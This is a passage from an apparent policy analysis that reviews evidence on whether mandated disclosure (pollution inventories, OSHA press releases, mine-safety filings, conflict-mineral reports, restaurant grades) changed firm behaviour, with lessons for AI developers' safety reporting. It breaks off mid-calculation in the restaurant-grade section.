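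It is even harder to credit disclosure with the whole 40 percent. No national figures exist from before the inventory, so releases may already have been falling. Large manufacturers all had to start reporting at about the same time, so there is no similar group of plants to compare them with. Other laws also pushed firms to cut releases. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and it also taxed ozone-depleting CFCs. Bazilchuk notes that the tax authorities used the inventory to collect that tax. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui treats the inventory's success as a common belief that still needed testing, and says the existing evidence came mainly from share prices.

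### Reductions on paper

Plants supply the inventory's numbers themselves, and they often calculate a release instead of measuring it. Suppose a factory uses a million pounds of a solvent each year and assumes that 2 percent evaporates. It reports a release of 20,000 pounds. The next year an engineer decides that 1 percent is a better assumption, and the factory reports 10,000 pounds. Even if the new estimate is more accurate, the factory's reported pollution has halved without any change in its actual emissions.

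*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared firms' reported emissions with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings.

They also checked the digits. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that start with the digit d:

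share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This comes to about 30 percent for the digit 1 and under 5 percent for the digit 9. For example, a quantity that grows at a steady rate has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but grow by only a ninth to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so it spends far more time starting with a 1. People who guess or invent figures tend to miss this pattern. If the monitors' readings for a chemical have it and the plants' reports don't, the reports look suspicious. Reports for lead and nitric acid, both of which the government regulated heavily, failed the test.

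Neither method can prove that a particular plant lied. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, and odd digits can come from careless rounding. The digit test can also miss the simplest way to cheat. If every plant reported half its true figure, the numbers would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying them all by the same amount doesn't change the pattern. The inventory's figures as a whole do fit the law, but for this reason the fit is only mildly reassuring.

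Self-reported data on lead emissions seem to have become more accurate. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied digit tests to the data around a change in regulation and found an improvement, which they call a puzzle, in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*. But researchers still have no standard way to check such data after the fact, according to *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers*, a 2026 review of pollution databases around the world. The review cites a 2014 European assessment that found some facilities had underreported pollutants such as heavy metals or left them out.

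The inventory may well have made American industry cleaner, and the share-price studies give some reason to think so. But the fall in reported releases reflects both real cuts and changes in how firms calculated them, and nobody has a convincing estimate of how much each contributed. An AI developer has even more room to improve its reported results without becoming safer, because it designs many of the tests itself. Researchers who want to know whether a mandate worked need a comparison group and, ideally, a measurement that the reporting firms don't control.

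### Greenhouse gases: firms compared with similar firms

In 2013 Britain began requiring companies listed on the stock market to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares these companies with companies elsewhere in Europe. Emissions might have been falling everywhere, so the paper subtracts the change in the other European firms' emissions from the change in the British firms' emissions. By that measure, the British firms cut their emissions by about 8 percent.

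Other estimates for the same law are about twice as large. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, put the cut in emissions at about 16 percent. Downar and colleagues estimated 14 to 18 percent in a 2020 working paper, but 8 percent in the published version. All of these estimates show a cut, but its size clearly depends a lot on the choice of firms and methods, since it halved between two versions of the same paper. Britain also began charging power stations a minimum price for carbon in 2013, so any estimate has to separate the effects of the two policies.

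The United States began requiring thousands of industrial facilities to report their greenhouse gas emissions in 2010. Reported emissions have fallen steadily since 2011, but the Environmental Integrity Project's *2024 Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* attributes most of the decline to power companies switching away from coal. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, studies manufacturing plants instead, focusing on those whose emissions were mostly unavailable to the public before. These plants cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after the data were published. Power companies' switch from coal can't explain that drop, but cheap natural gas also gave factories a reason to change fuels in the same years.

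According to Tomar, the plants improved partly because managers used the data to compare their own plants with their competitors'. A manager who had thought a plant was about average could now see that it was among the worst. Measuring emissions without publishing them appears to have done little, so firms did not improve simply by learning about their own emissions. Managers also seem to have worried about future legislation, because a plant that stands out as dirty has more to lose if Congress later limits emissions.

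If that is right, part of the effect came from the threat of stricter rules, which was separate from the disclosure law. The same reporting duty might achieve much less in a country where nobody expected such rules. The most important reader was also a competitor, and usual accounts of disclosure mention only worried citizens and angry customers.

### Drinking water and fracking: pressure from people who can't leave

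In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations, even though most households can't switch suppliers in response. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice.

*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) used this difference to study 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Among the larger utilities that had to mail their reports, the policy reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

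Those effects are large, given that many people presumably threw the letter away. The study's main weakness is that large utilities differ from small ones in other ways that may have affected the results. They have more engineers and easier access to money, and the 1996 law also set up a loan fund for improving water systems. The study covers a single state, and utilities generally take their own water samples. Still, the water reports seem to have worked even though customers couldn't switch utilities. That is encouraging for AI, because most of the people it could harm aren't customers at all.

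Fracking offers a test with better measurements. Companies pump water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to fracture rock and release oil or gas, and the wastewater that comes back up is very salty. As fracking spread, US states began to require disclosure about fracked wells. In *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) examined salts in rivers and streams that can reveal contamination from fracking, and found that disclosure laws reduced fracking's impact on surface water by 9 to 14 percent. Drilling did not fall significantly, so most of the improvement came from cleaner work at each well, including fewer wastewater spills.

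The salt readings came from water monitors, so drillers could not have produced this result by changing what they reported. The improvement was greater where local media were strong and residents were more active in civic groups and protests. Bonetti and colleagues conclude that the laws worked by helping campaigners pressure the companies.

*Large-Sample Evidence on the Impact of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development*, by the same three economists, had found that new wells raised salt concentrations only slightly. Cutting that small increase by a tenth may do little for anyone's health, although salt is only a marker and spills can carry more harmful substances. A state that requires drillers to disclose may also tighten its other drilling rules around the same time, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

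The disclosures also had gaps. Many states had companies list their chemicals on FracFocus, a public website, but let them withhold ingredients they claimed as trade secrets. Missing ingredients are a serious problem for a doctor treating someone who has been exposed. They may have mattered less to campaigners, who could still find out which company had fracked which well, and when. An incomplete report can evidently be useful if it shows people which companies to watch.

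### Publicizing what inspectors found

The strongest evidence comes from workplace safety. The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), can inspect only a tiny fraction of workplaces in a year. In 2009 it adopted a national policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The release named the employer and described the violations. David Michaels, who ran the agency, called the policy "regulation by shaming." Only about 1 percent of inspections ended in fines large enough to trigger a press release.

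Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, asked whether a press release about one workplace made others safer. Places with terrible employers may differ from other places in many ways, so a simple comparison would mislead. The fine cutoff for press releases came close to creating an experiment, because a plant fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, and small differences between inspectors can easily account for the gap. OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay just below it. In a 2017 draft, Johnson confirmed that fines did not bunch on either side of the cutoff and that the plants on both sides had similar histories.

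Johnson then looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. Managers there would have been the most likely to see the story, because OSHA sent its press releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

OSHA did not follow its own rule closely. A fine just above the cutoff raised the probability of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Johnson therefore estimated the effect in two steps, which his published appendix sets out. If the fined plant was just above the line, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations at its neighbors. But the cutoff had produced an extra press release in only about a quarter of those cases, so each release must have had about four times that effect:

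0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

Neighboring workplaces otherwise averaged 2.3 violations per inspection, so this is a drop of 73 percent. The division is valid only if the cutoff affected the neighbors solely through press releases, which seems reasonable here. In the draft, Johnson tried the same calculation with arbitrary cutoffs and found no effect. He also found no effect on nearby workplaces in other sectors, which had much less reason to pay attention to the press releases.

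The size of the effect, 73 percent, is less certain than its existence. Johnson's standard error gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. The top of that range is impossible, since the neighbors had only 2.3 violations to begin with, and the bottom would be a drop of less than a fifth. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports that the estimated effect shrinks with distance, to 36 percent within ten kilometers and about 30 percent within 50.

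Johnson estimates that OSHA would have had to carry out 210 more inspections to deter as many violations as one press release. In the draft, Johnson had put the number at "at least 40". That estimate included only the 20 or so inspections that typically took place within five kilometers, and assumed that each of those workplaces improved at least twice as much as it would have after being inspected itself. Most of the increase to 210 seems to come from counting workplaces farther away. In slides from 2022, Johnson puts the improvement across the whole 50-kilometer area at 75 percent of what inspecting every workplace would achieve. The figure of 210 thus depends on how large an area is counted and on an estimate of how much good an ordinary inspection does, though even 40 would be a remarkable effect for a one-page press release.

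Workers also seem to have suffered fewer serious accidents. According to the draft, inspections prompted by a death or several hospitalizations fell by 47 percent at workplaces near a plant just above the cutoff. Such accidents are rare, and the result is barely statistically significant.

### Why other employers responded

Employers may simply have learned that OSHA was more active than they thought. If so, one would expect them to fix the hazards mentioned in the press release and leave the rest. In the published appendix, violations of the rules mentioned in the press release fell by 0.22 per inspection, the same amount as violations of all other rules. Johnson takes similar results in the draft as evidence against this explanation. But violations of the mentioned rules were less common to begin with, so they fell by a larger percentage, 25 percent compared with 15 percent. Some employers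 probably did learn where inspectors were looking.

Fear of workers' reactions seems to have mattered more. A press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection within ten kilometers in areas with strong unions, but made essentially no difference in areas with weak ones. Johnson found the same pattern when he compared states that restrict unions' power to collect fees with states that don't. Unionized areas differ from others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than the cutoff provides. But it makes sense that workers can do more with news of a hazard if they have the power to bargain over it.

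Newspapers mattered too. The effect was more than twice as large where the main local paper was small, and small papers were the most likely to carry the story. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) similarly found that emissions from plants in the Toxics Release Inventory got more coverage when there were more newspapers nearby.

In at least one case, a customer reacted to the publicity. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized its safety violations, according to a summary of the research by Duke University, where Johnson works. OSHA's former director, according to the same summary, had heard from company lawyers that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

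Government inspectors, rather than the employers, found these hazards and set the fines, and OSHA then chose to publicize the worst cases. A company therefore could not avoid the publicity by describing its hazards more favorably. (US mine owners have to include inspectors' findings in their financial reports, mainly for investors to read.) In most AI disclosure, by contrast, the developer examines its own model and writes up the results. Johnson's study is good evidence that publicity can change how firms behave, but it gives little reason to expect the same from reports that firms write themselves.

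The policy also depended on OSHA continuing to inspect workplaces and publicize what it found. In early 2025, *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (Humber, 2025) reported that the agency had issued no press releases since President Trump took office. OSHA was issuing them again by 2026, including one in August about a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer that faced $496,000 in fines (OSHA, *News Releases*, 2026). But OSHA has less to publicize when it inspects less, and Mondaq's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm* quotes a letter saying that the agency carried out 20 percent fewer inspections from April to September 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

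### What the successful cases had in common

In the cases where disclosure worked, people could count or measure the hazard, whether it was carbon dioxide emissions, salt in a stream, contaminants in tap water, or machines without guards. They measured it repeatedly and in roughly the same way, so a firm that improved could show it. They could also compare hundreds or thousands of similar plants, which helped managers see how their own plants ranked and helped economists work out whether the policy had any effect.

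People can also count training compute, but a developer can make a model safer without changing it. The results of dangerous-capability tests are closer to what matters. However, developers run different tests on different models, and a test that was hard last year may not be very informative this year. There are also only a handful of frontier developers. Even if the AI laws work, economists may never be able to show it as convincingly as Johnson did.

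For disclosure to work, somebody also had to be able to respond to it. Unions could bargain, campaigners could protest, and Congress could pass a climate law. AI developers' own staff may matter more than their customers. Few staff belong to unions, but skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily find another job, which gives them some of the leverage a union would. They would still need to learn something new from a report, most likely about a competitor or another part of their own company.

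An average improvement is less reassuring for AI than for carbon dioxide, because the single worst developer could cause a catastrophe. In Johnson's study, at least, publicity seems to have reduced bad records proportionally more than ordinary ones. The appendix shows that among neighbors of a plant just above the cutoff, the share of inspections that found any violation fell by 8 percentage points from 71 percent, or about a ninth. The share that found more than four violations fell by 4 points from 15 percent, or about a quarter.

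## Did reporting to investors change how firms behave?

American companies have had to report their finances to investors since the 1930s, half a century before factories had to report their pollution. Economists have mostly studied whether these reports help investors value shares. For AI, it matters more whether reporting to investors changes conduct that harms other people. Reports can easily help investors without reducing that harm, because shareholders can profit from a company that pollutes a river other people drink from. Most of the people an AI developer could harm likewise don't own its shares.

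### Did the securities laws help investors?

The Securities Act of 1933 made companies disclose their finances when selling new securities to the public. A 1934 act made companies listed on a stock exchange file regular reports, and it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the rules.

The economist George Stigler tested the first law in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964). He took new share issues from the 1920s and from 1949 to 1955 and tracked each against the market for five years. Buyers in the later period did little better than buyers in the 1920s, so he concluded that the law had done little for buyers. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that his data contained errors and that the corrected figures favored the SEC. A depression and a world war also separated the two groups of buyers, a deeper problem that neither side could do much about.

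In *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973), George Benston compared companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had published their sales before the 1934 act required it, about 60 percent of those he studied, with companies that had not. If the law gave investors valuable news, the second group's shares should have behaved differently from the first group's once it took effect. Benston found no such difference. But sales are only one item in a company's accounts, and the law covered every company on the exchange. If it made investors trust the whole market more, both groups would have gained, and his comparison would not have shown the gain.

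Later extensions of the law are more informative because they left some firms unaffected, which allows a comparison. In 1964 Congress applied the reporting rules to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter," through dealers instead of on an exchange. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared these companies with listed ones that already had to report. Between the time the law was proposed and the time it took force, shares in the most affected companies gained 11.5 to 22.1 percent more than one would otherwise expect. They also gained about 3.5 percent in the weeks around the companies' announcements that they had begun to comply. In a condensed version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues conclude that the benefits to shareholders substantially outweighed the cost of compliance.

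Part of that gain may have come at the expense of insiders, who could no longer profit from what only they knew. The law also introduced rules on shareholder votes and insiders' trades, so published accounts alone don't explain the whole effect. Greenstone and colleagues suggest that disclosure made managers focus more narrowly on shareholder value, a change in behavior that wouldn't necessarily benefit workers or people living near the firms.

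Smaller companies reacted very differently in 1999, when the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation service for small stocks, began to require SEC reports from every company it listed. *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) found that roughly three quarters of the companies that had not been filing reports refused to start and lost their place on the service. Most of them moved to the Pink Sheets, a market with almost no disclosure rules. Shares in the companies that had filed all along rose and became easier to trade.

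Bushee and Leuz's results are good news for investors who stayed with reporting firms, but much less so for anyone who wanted information about the firms that left. A study of only the companies that stayed on the service would have missed these departures, which were the largest response to the rule. Developers could similarly avoid AI laws that start at a compute threshold by staying below it, though giving up compute would presumably hurt a frontier developer more than moving to the Pink Sheets hurt a tiny mining company.

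### Why people believe audited accounts

Suppose a software company reports $600 million in revenue. Accounting rules determine when a sale counts, so the company can't simply book a five-year contract as income on the day the customer signs. An outside auditor examines a sample of the contracts and writes to customers to confirm what they owe and to banks to confirm what they hold. The accounts must also be consistent, so money the company claims to have received must appear as cash, as a debt someone owes it, or as something it bought.

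False statements to investors also carry legal risks. Under the 1933 act, people who buy newly issued shares can sue over a materially false statement without proving that the company meant to deceive. The directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly, and the auditor is liable for the accounts it certified. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs have had to certify their companies' reports personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

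The people who read company reports also have reasons to check them. Analysts compare a firm's figures with its competitors', and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a strong reason to look for fraud. A pension fund that believes a false report can lose its members' money.

Financial reporting and auditing still fail fairly often. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001, while also earning large consulting fees from it. Andersen's own collapse forced its other clients to hire new auditors, who examined them with fresh suspicion. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used this episode to estimate that about two thirds of corporate fraud normally goes unnoticed, and that around one in ten large listed companies commits securities fraud in an average year.

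Reports on a company's social conduct usually have much weaker support than financial reports. The Economics Observatory, a British research website, contrasts accounting standards with the "alphabet soup" of recommendations that companies follow for social responsibility reports. AI safety reports are closer to social responsibility reports than to financial ones. Accounting has rules for when a company can record a sale, but there is no agreed rule for when a model "provides meaningful help" with a biological weapon, so even an honest outside auditor of an AI developer would have less to check against.

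### Mine-safety records that were already public

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Inspectors had cited the mine for more than 600 safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. A West Virginia senator responded by adding a disclosure requirement to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform Congress passed that July.

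The resulting rule, the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), covers mine owners that file reports with the commission. They must include violations, penalties and deaths at their mines in their regular financial reports. They must also file a separate notice, Form 8-K, after receiving certain serious orders from inspectors, such as an "imminent danger order," issued when a hazard could kill or badly injure someone before the operator can remove it.

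This duty was unusual because it revealed almost no new information. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mine inspectorate, already published the same records on its website. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) therefore studies the effect of moving public facts to a place where investors look. It compares mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not, before and after the law.

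Citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent at the reporting companies' mines, relative to other mines, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where three of the researchers worked. Citations were measured per hour of inspection, so the drop doesn't simply reflect shorter inspections. Labor productivity fell by 0.9 percent, which is consistent with companies having spent more time and money on safety. The sample included 151 SEC-registered owners.

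Inspectors write the citations, so the drop in citations is harder to fake than a drop in a company's own pollution estimate. Mine operators report injuries themselves and could have left some out, but injuries fell by a similar amount to citations, which is reassuring.

A bigger worry is that after the same explosion, inspectors began making surprise "impact inspections" of mines with poor records. By the end of 2013, mines that had received an impact inspection and at least one follow-up had 19 percent fewer violations per inspection hour, according to figures the inspectorate's head gave in ISHN, a safety trade magazine. Some of those mines would have improved anyway, since the agency picked them when they looked their worst. But if SEC-registered companies owned a disproportionate share of the inspected mines, the study's estimate of the effect of disclosure could include the effect of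 the inspections.

Investors reacted more strongly to imminent danger orders when companies reported them in an 8-K, even though the inspectorate already published the orders on its website. Chicago Booth reports that mutual funds cut their ownership of a company more than twice as much when it filed an 8-K as when the order appeared only on the website. Funds dedicated to socially responsible investing reacted particularly strongly. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse with an 8-K.

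The evidence on share prices is weaker than the evidence on safety. An earlier draft by the same researchers, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put the average loss after an 8-K about an imminent danger order at 0.39 percent. For a company worth $5 billion, that is about $20 million, while a loss of 1.4 percent would be $70 million. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen 2020) found no market reaction to coal companies' safety disclosures and only mixed evidence of a reaction to fatal accidents. Olsen studied periodic reports, which list routine violations weeks after the event, so investors may ignore those and still react to an urgent notice.

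Managers may also have acted without waiting for the market to react. A chief executive who signs a report listing safety violations has to see the list, as chemical executives did when they signed their pollution totals.

Karen Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, objects that the disclosure duty does not cover mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. Miners at privately owned mines are just as vulnerable. AI rules that relied on securities filings would have the same gap, because a developer can stay private for years.

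Still, this is some of the most useful evidence for designing an AI reporting duty. The state AI laws let developers publish their safety reports on their own websites, where few investors are likely to look. Putting the main findings in a document that the chief executive signs and fund managers already read would cost very little, and the mine study suggests that this could change behavior even if the facts are already public. The study is weaker evidence about facts that the company produces itself, because government inspectors had found the hazards, as they had with the workplace press releases.

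### Conflict minerals: reports from companies that didn't know

Another section of the Dodd-Frank Act dealt with tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbors. Armed groups there make money by controlling mines and taxing miners, and the metals end up in phones, cars and jewelry. Since 2014, companies that report to the SEC and need these metals in their products have had to file a yearly report on where the metals came from. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that finds its purchases have funded a militia has to report it but faces no penalty for it.

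*Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (Kim and Davis, 2016) examined the first conflict minerals reports, from more than 1,300 companies. Almost 80 percent of the companies said they could not determine which country their minerals came from, and only 1 percent could say with confidence that their products were free of conflict minerals. Companies with large, scattered supply chains were less likely to be able to say so.

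Companies' knowledge of their mineral supply chains improved only modestly over ten years of reporting. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, sampled 100 of the 1,017 reports from 2023 for its final review, *Conflict Minerals* (2024). Of the companies that investigated their supply chains in depth, 62 percent could not determine where their minerals came from, compared with 67 percent in GAO's review of reports from 2015, a difference well within the margin of error. In 2015, 97 percent could not say whether their purchases had benefited armed groups. By 2023, 15 percent said they could tell, and all of them reported that no armed group had benefited.

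Tracing minerals to their source is hard because a manufacturer might have a thousand suppliers, several steps removed from any mine. When it sends them a questionnaire, some don't answer, and others list the sources for everything they sell, including products the manufacturer never bought. The smelters that process the ore would be a good place to check, because there are relatively few of them, but they regard their sources as commercial secrets. Some auditing programs therefore tell the manufacturer only that a smelter buys from "high-risk" or "low-risk" countries.

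The rules also let companies avoid an outside audit by staying vague, since only those that choose to call their products "DRC conflict free" need one. None of the companies in the sample made that claim, and just seven of the 1,017 filed an audit. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that making companies describe products as "not found to be" conflict free violated their freedom of speech. In 2017 SEC staff announced that they would not recommend action against companies that left out the account of their investigation. Mondaq reported in 2026 that little had changed since. Industry sources told GAO for its 2023 review that some companies may file incomplete reports or none because they don't expect the SEC to punish them.

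Yet companies did change what they bought. The EU Tax Observatory's *Supply Chain Due Diligence Impacts and Avoidance through Legal Havens* (2025) reports that the region's exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten fell by 76 percent across most trading partners after the law. For a buyer who can't tell a clean mine from a dirty one, the easiest way to comply is to avoid the whole region. As the title suggests, some trade escaped the rule by going through other countries.

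Congolese miners lost work as a result. A 2023 study that GAO cites found 42 to 51 percent fewer workers at the mines for these three metals, and it suggests that some of the men who lost their jobs had more reason to join militias. Gold is easier to smuggle, and armed groups increasingly fought over gold mines instead. GAO found no sign that the rule reduced violence in eastern Congo, and it estimated that the chance of a violent event in a given month rose by 43 to 95 percent in the affected territories with gold mines.

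Those figures probably overstate the harm the reports caused. GAO started counting the rule's effects in July 2010, when Congress passed the act, although companies did not file anything until 2014. In September 2010 Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces for six months, and GAO used the ban to help define which territories the rule had affected. Its comparison therefore combines the effects of the ban, the buyers' withdrawal and the disclosure. The SEC objected on several grounds, including that GAO had attributed the effects of the act to the SEC's rule. GAO replied that companies and governments had acted in anticipation of the rule. That is true, but it makes the effect of the reports themselves impossible to isolate.

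Some evidence suggests that reporting did change how firms behave. Baik, Even-Tov and Han (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, found that companies bought more responsibly when the public paid more attention to their reports, and that demand rose for metals from certified smelters. A similar California law, which makes companies describe how they guard against human rights abuses by suppliers, also seems to have worked. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022) found that companies checked their suppliers more and that the suppliers' records improved, especially where campaigning groups applied more pressure.

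Even poor reports can push companies to act, but companies may respond by avoiding whatever is easiest to avoid. An AI developer is better placed than a phone maker in one respect, because it knows how much compute it used and who can access the weights. But it may not know whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Reporting "we found no evidence of this" can be as honest and as uninformative as the phone maker's answer about its tantalum.

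### Mortgage securities: long documents and short ratings

Investors who bought mortgage securities before 2008 had plenty of information and had their own money at stake. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the payments. Losses hit the lowest-ranking, or junior, claims first. Suppose a $100 million pool has $20 million in junior claims. If half the loans default and the lender recovers half of what those borrowers owe, the pool loses $25 million. The junior investors lose everything, and the senior investors lose $5 million of their $80 million.

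The senior claims usually carried a triple-A rating, the highest available, from an agency that the seller paid. Buyers could also read a prospectus of a hundred pages or more that described the loans and the order in which investors would be paid. But SEC rules did not yet require data on each loan, and some of the information was false. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) found that 7 to 14 percent of loans had false information about the borrower's stake in the home. Those loans defaulted far more often than similar loans that were reported accurately.

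But the prospectuses for mortgage securities contained enough to worry a careful reader. Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* (2010) describes one such reader, the California fund manager Michael Burry, who read dozens of them and made a fortune betting against the securities. Most buyers relied on credit ratings instead. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its triple-A rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and it eventually downgraded 83 percent of those it had rated triple-A that year.

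Manuel Adelino tested how much buyers of mortgage-backed securities knew beyond the ratings in *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009). An investor who spots a bad pool of mortgages should demand a higher interest rate, so rates at the time of sale should predict later trouble among securities with the same rating. They did for lower-rated securities, but not for triple-A securities, which made up about 90 percent of the market.

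The sellers had disclosed much the same information to buyers of junior and triple-A claims. The junior buyers expected to take the first losses, so they had a reason to study the loans, whereas the triple-A buyers thought someone else had studied them. A government office or large customer that reads only the evaluator's verdict in a 200-page report on an AI model likewise depends on the evaluator, and adding another 100 pages won't change that.

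In 2014 the SEC adopted a rule requiring sellers of mortgage securities registered for public sale to disclose data on every loan, starting in November 2016. Sellers of home-loan securities have since made nearly all new deals privately with large investors, and the requirement doesn't apply to private deals.

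## Did disclosure to consumers protect them?

Even professional investors left much of a mortgage prospectus unread, so ordinary borrowers are unlikely to read their home loan documents more carefully. Short grades and ratings have a better record. They can change what people buy and sometimes what firms sell. But the best-known evidence that a grade protected people's health turned out to be weak, and publishing how often heart surgeons' patients died seems to have left some patients worse off.

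### The case that disclosure fails

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that people mostly don't read disclosures and can't use them when they do. Home loans illustrate both problems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts 50 disclosure forms for federal home loans in the United States and says they don't curb predatory lending. A borrower who read them all would still have to work out what happens to her payments if the interest rate rises in three years.

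Nearly every app and website has a privacy notice, and a reader who dislikes one usually can't negotiate. Patients often sign medical consent forms when they are frightened and mainly want to know what the doctor would do. Whalen, in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, mentions that an iTunes customer faced 15,000 words before a 99-cent download, which would take an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

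Any one of these notices may be reasonable, but nobody has time to read them all. In a later book, the two professors imagine a day in the life of someone who tries. Bubb's review of the book, *TMI?*, describes this person pausing the morning news to read the fine print in a commercial, then having more to read closely at breakfast.

Lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules because they cost the government little and few people want to argue against informing the public. The rules also let a legislature respond to a scandal without banning or taxing anything. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." It can do harm, for example, by taking the place of a rule that would have helped. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) advises policymakers to decide which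 problems need real regulation and then work out what kind would help.

### Products can improve even if few people read

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, says he agrees with roughly 85 percent of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument. His main objection is that they never say what would count as success, and every disclosure fails if the bar is high enough. They also chose their examples selectively, leaving out voluntary disclosure and acknowledging some moderate successes, especially among rating systems, without discussing them.

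Craswell distinguishes two aims of disclosure laws. "Static" disclosure helps people choose among products already on sale, while "dynamic" disclosure gives sellers a reason to improve those products. Dynamic disclosure can work even if most buyers ignore the information.

A few customers who read disclosures can protect the rest from small abuses, but probably not from very profitable ones. Suppose a lender has 100,000 customers, each bringing in $40 a year in profit, and 5 percent of them compare late fees. If those 5,000 would leave over a high fee, the lender would lose $200,000 a year. It would therefore give up as much as $2 per customer in fees to keep them, and the other 95,000 would benefit too. But if the high fees bring in $20 per customer, the lender will keep charging them and accept losing the 5,000.

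Sellers may also improve the number they disclose instead of the product. Craswell cites the "tar and nicotine derby," in which cigarette makers competed to advertise lower figures. Smokers who switched to those brands tended to inhale more deeply, so the advertised tar fell much faster than the harm.

### Restaurant grades and the salmonella outbreak

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to introduce grades, based on health inspections, for restaurants to display in their windows. The policy took effect in January 1998, although each city could decide whether to make posting compulsory.

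*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grades raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before grading began, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterward, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B.

Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records, which neither inspectors nor restaurants controlled, because inspectors might have become more lenient. Admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. That figure became famous, Fung, Graham and Weil made restaurant grades their model of good disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted similar grades.

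*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced the 20 percent result and then showed why it was probably wrong. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, but older records show that Southern California had just been through one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. Infections were already falling across the region before Los Angeles graded any restaurants. In neighboring Orange County, which had no grades, the salmonella rate fell by 41 percent in 1998, compared with 20 percent in Los Angeles.

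The outbreak had not affected Northern California, so a comparison with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades. To check this, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, and found about the same apparent effect.

The method also had a statistical flaw. Jin and Leslie wanted to compare Los Angeles with other places, and also to compare food poisoning with digestive illnesses that restaurants don't cause, such as ulcers. Ho and colleagues did this using the rest of Southern California. In logarithms, where −0.19 means a fall of about 17 percent, food poisoning changed by −0.19 in both places. Other digestive illnesses rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The effect of the grades is the difference between the two comparisons:

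(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

That is essentially zero. But the original model assumed that both kinds of illness followed a single trend outside Los Angeles. The average of −0.19 and 0.09 is −0.05:

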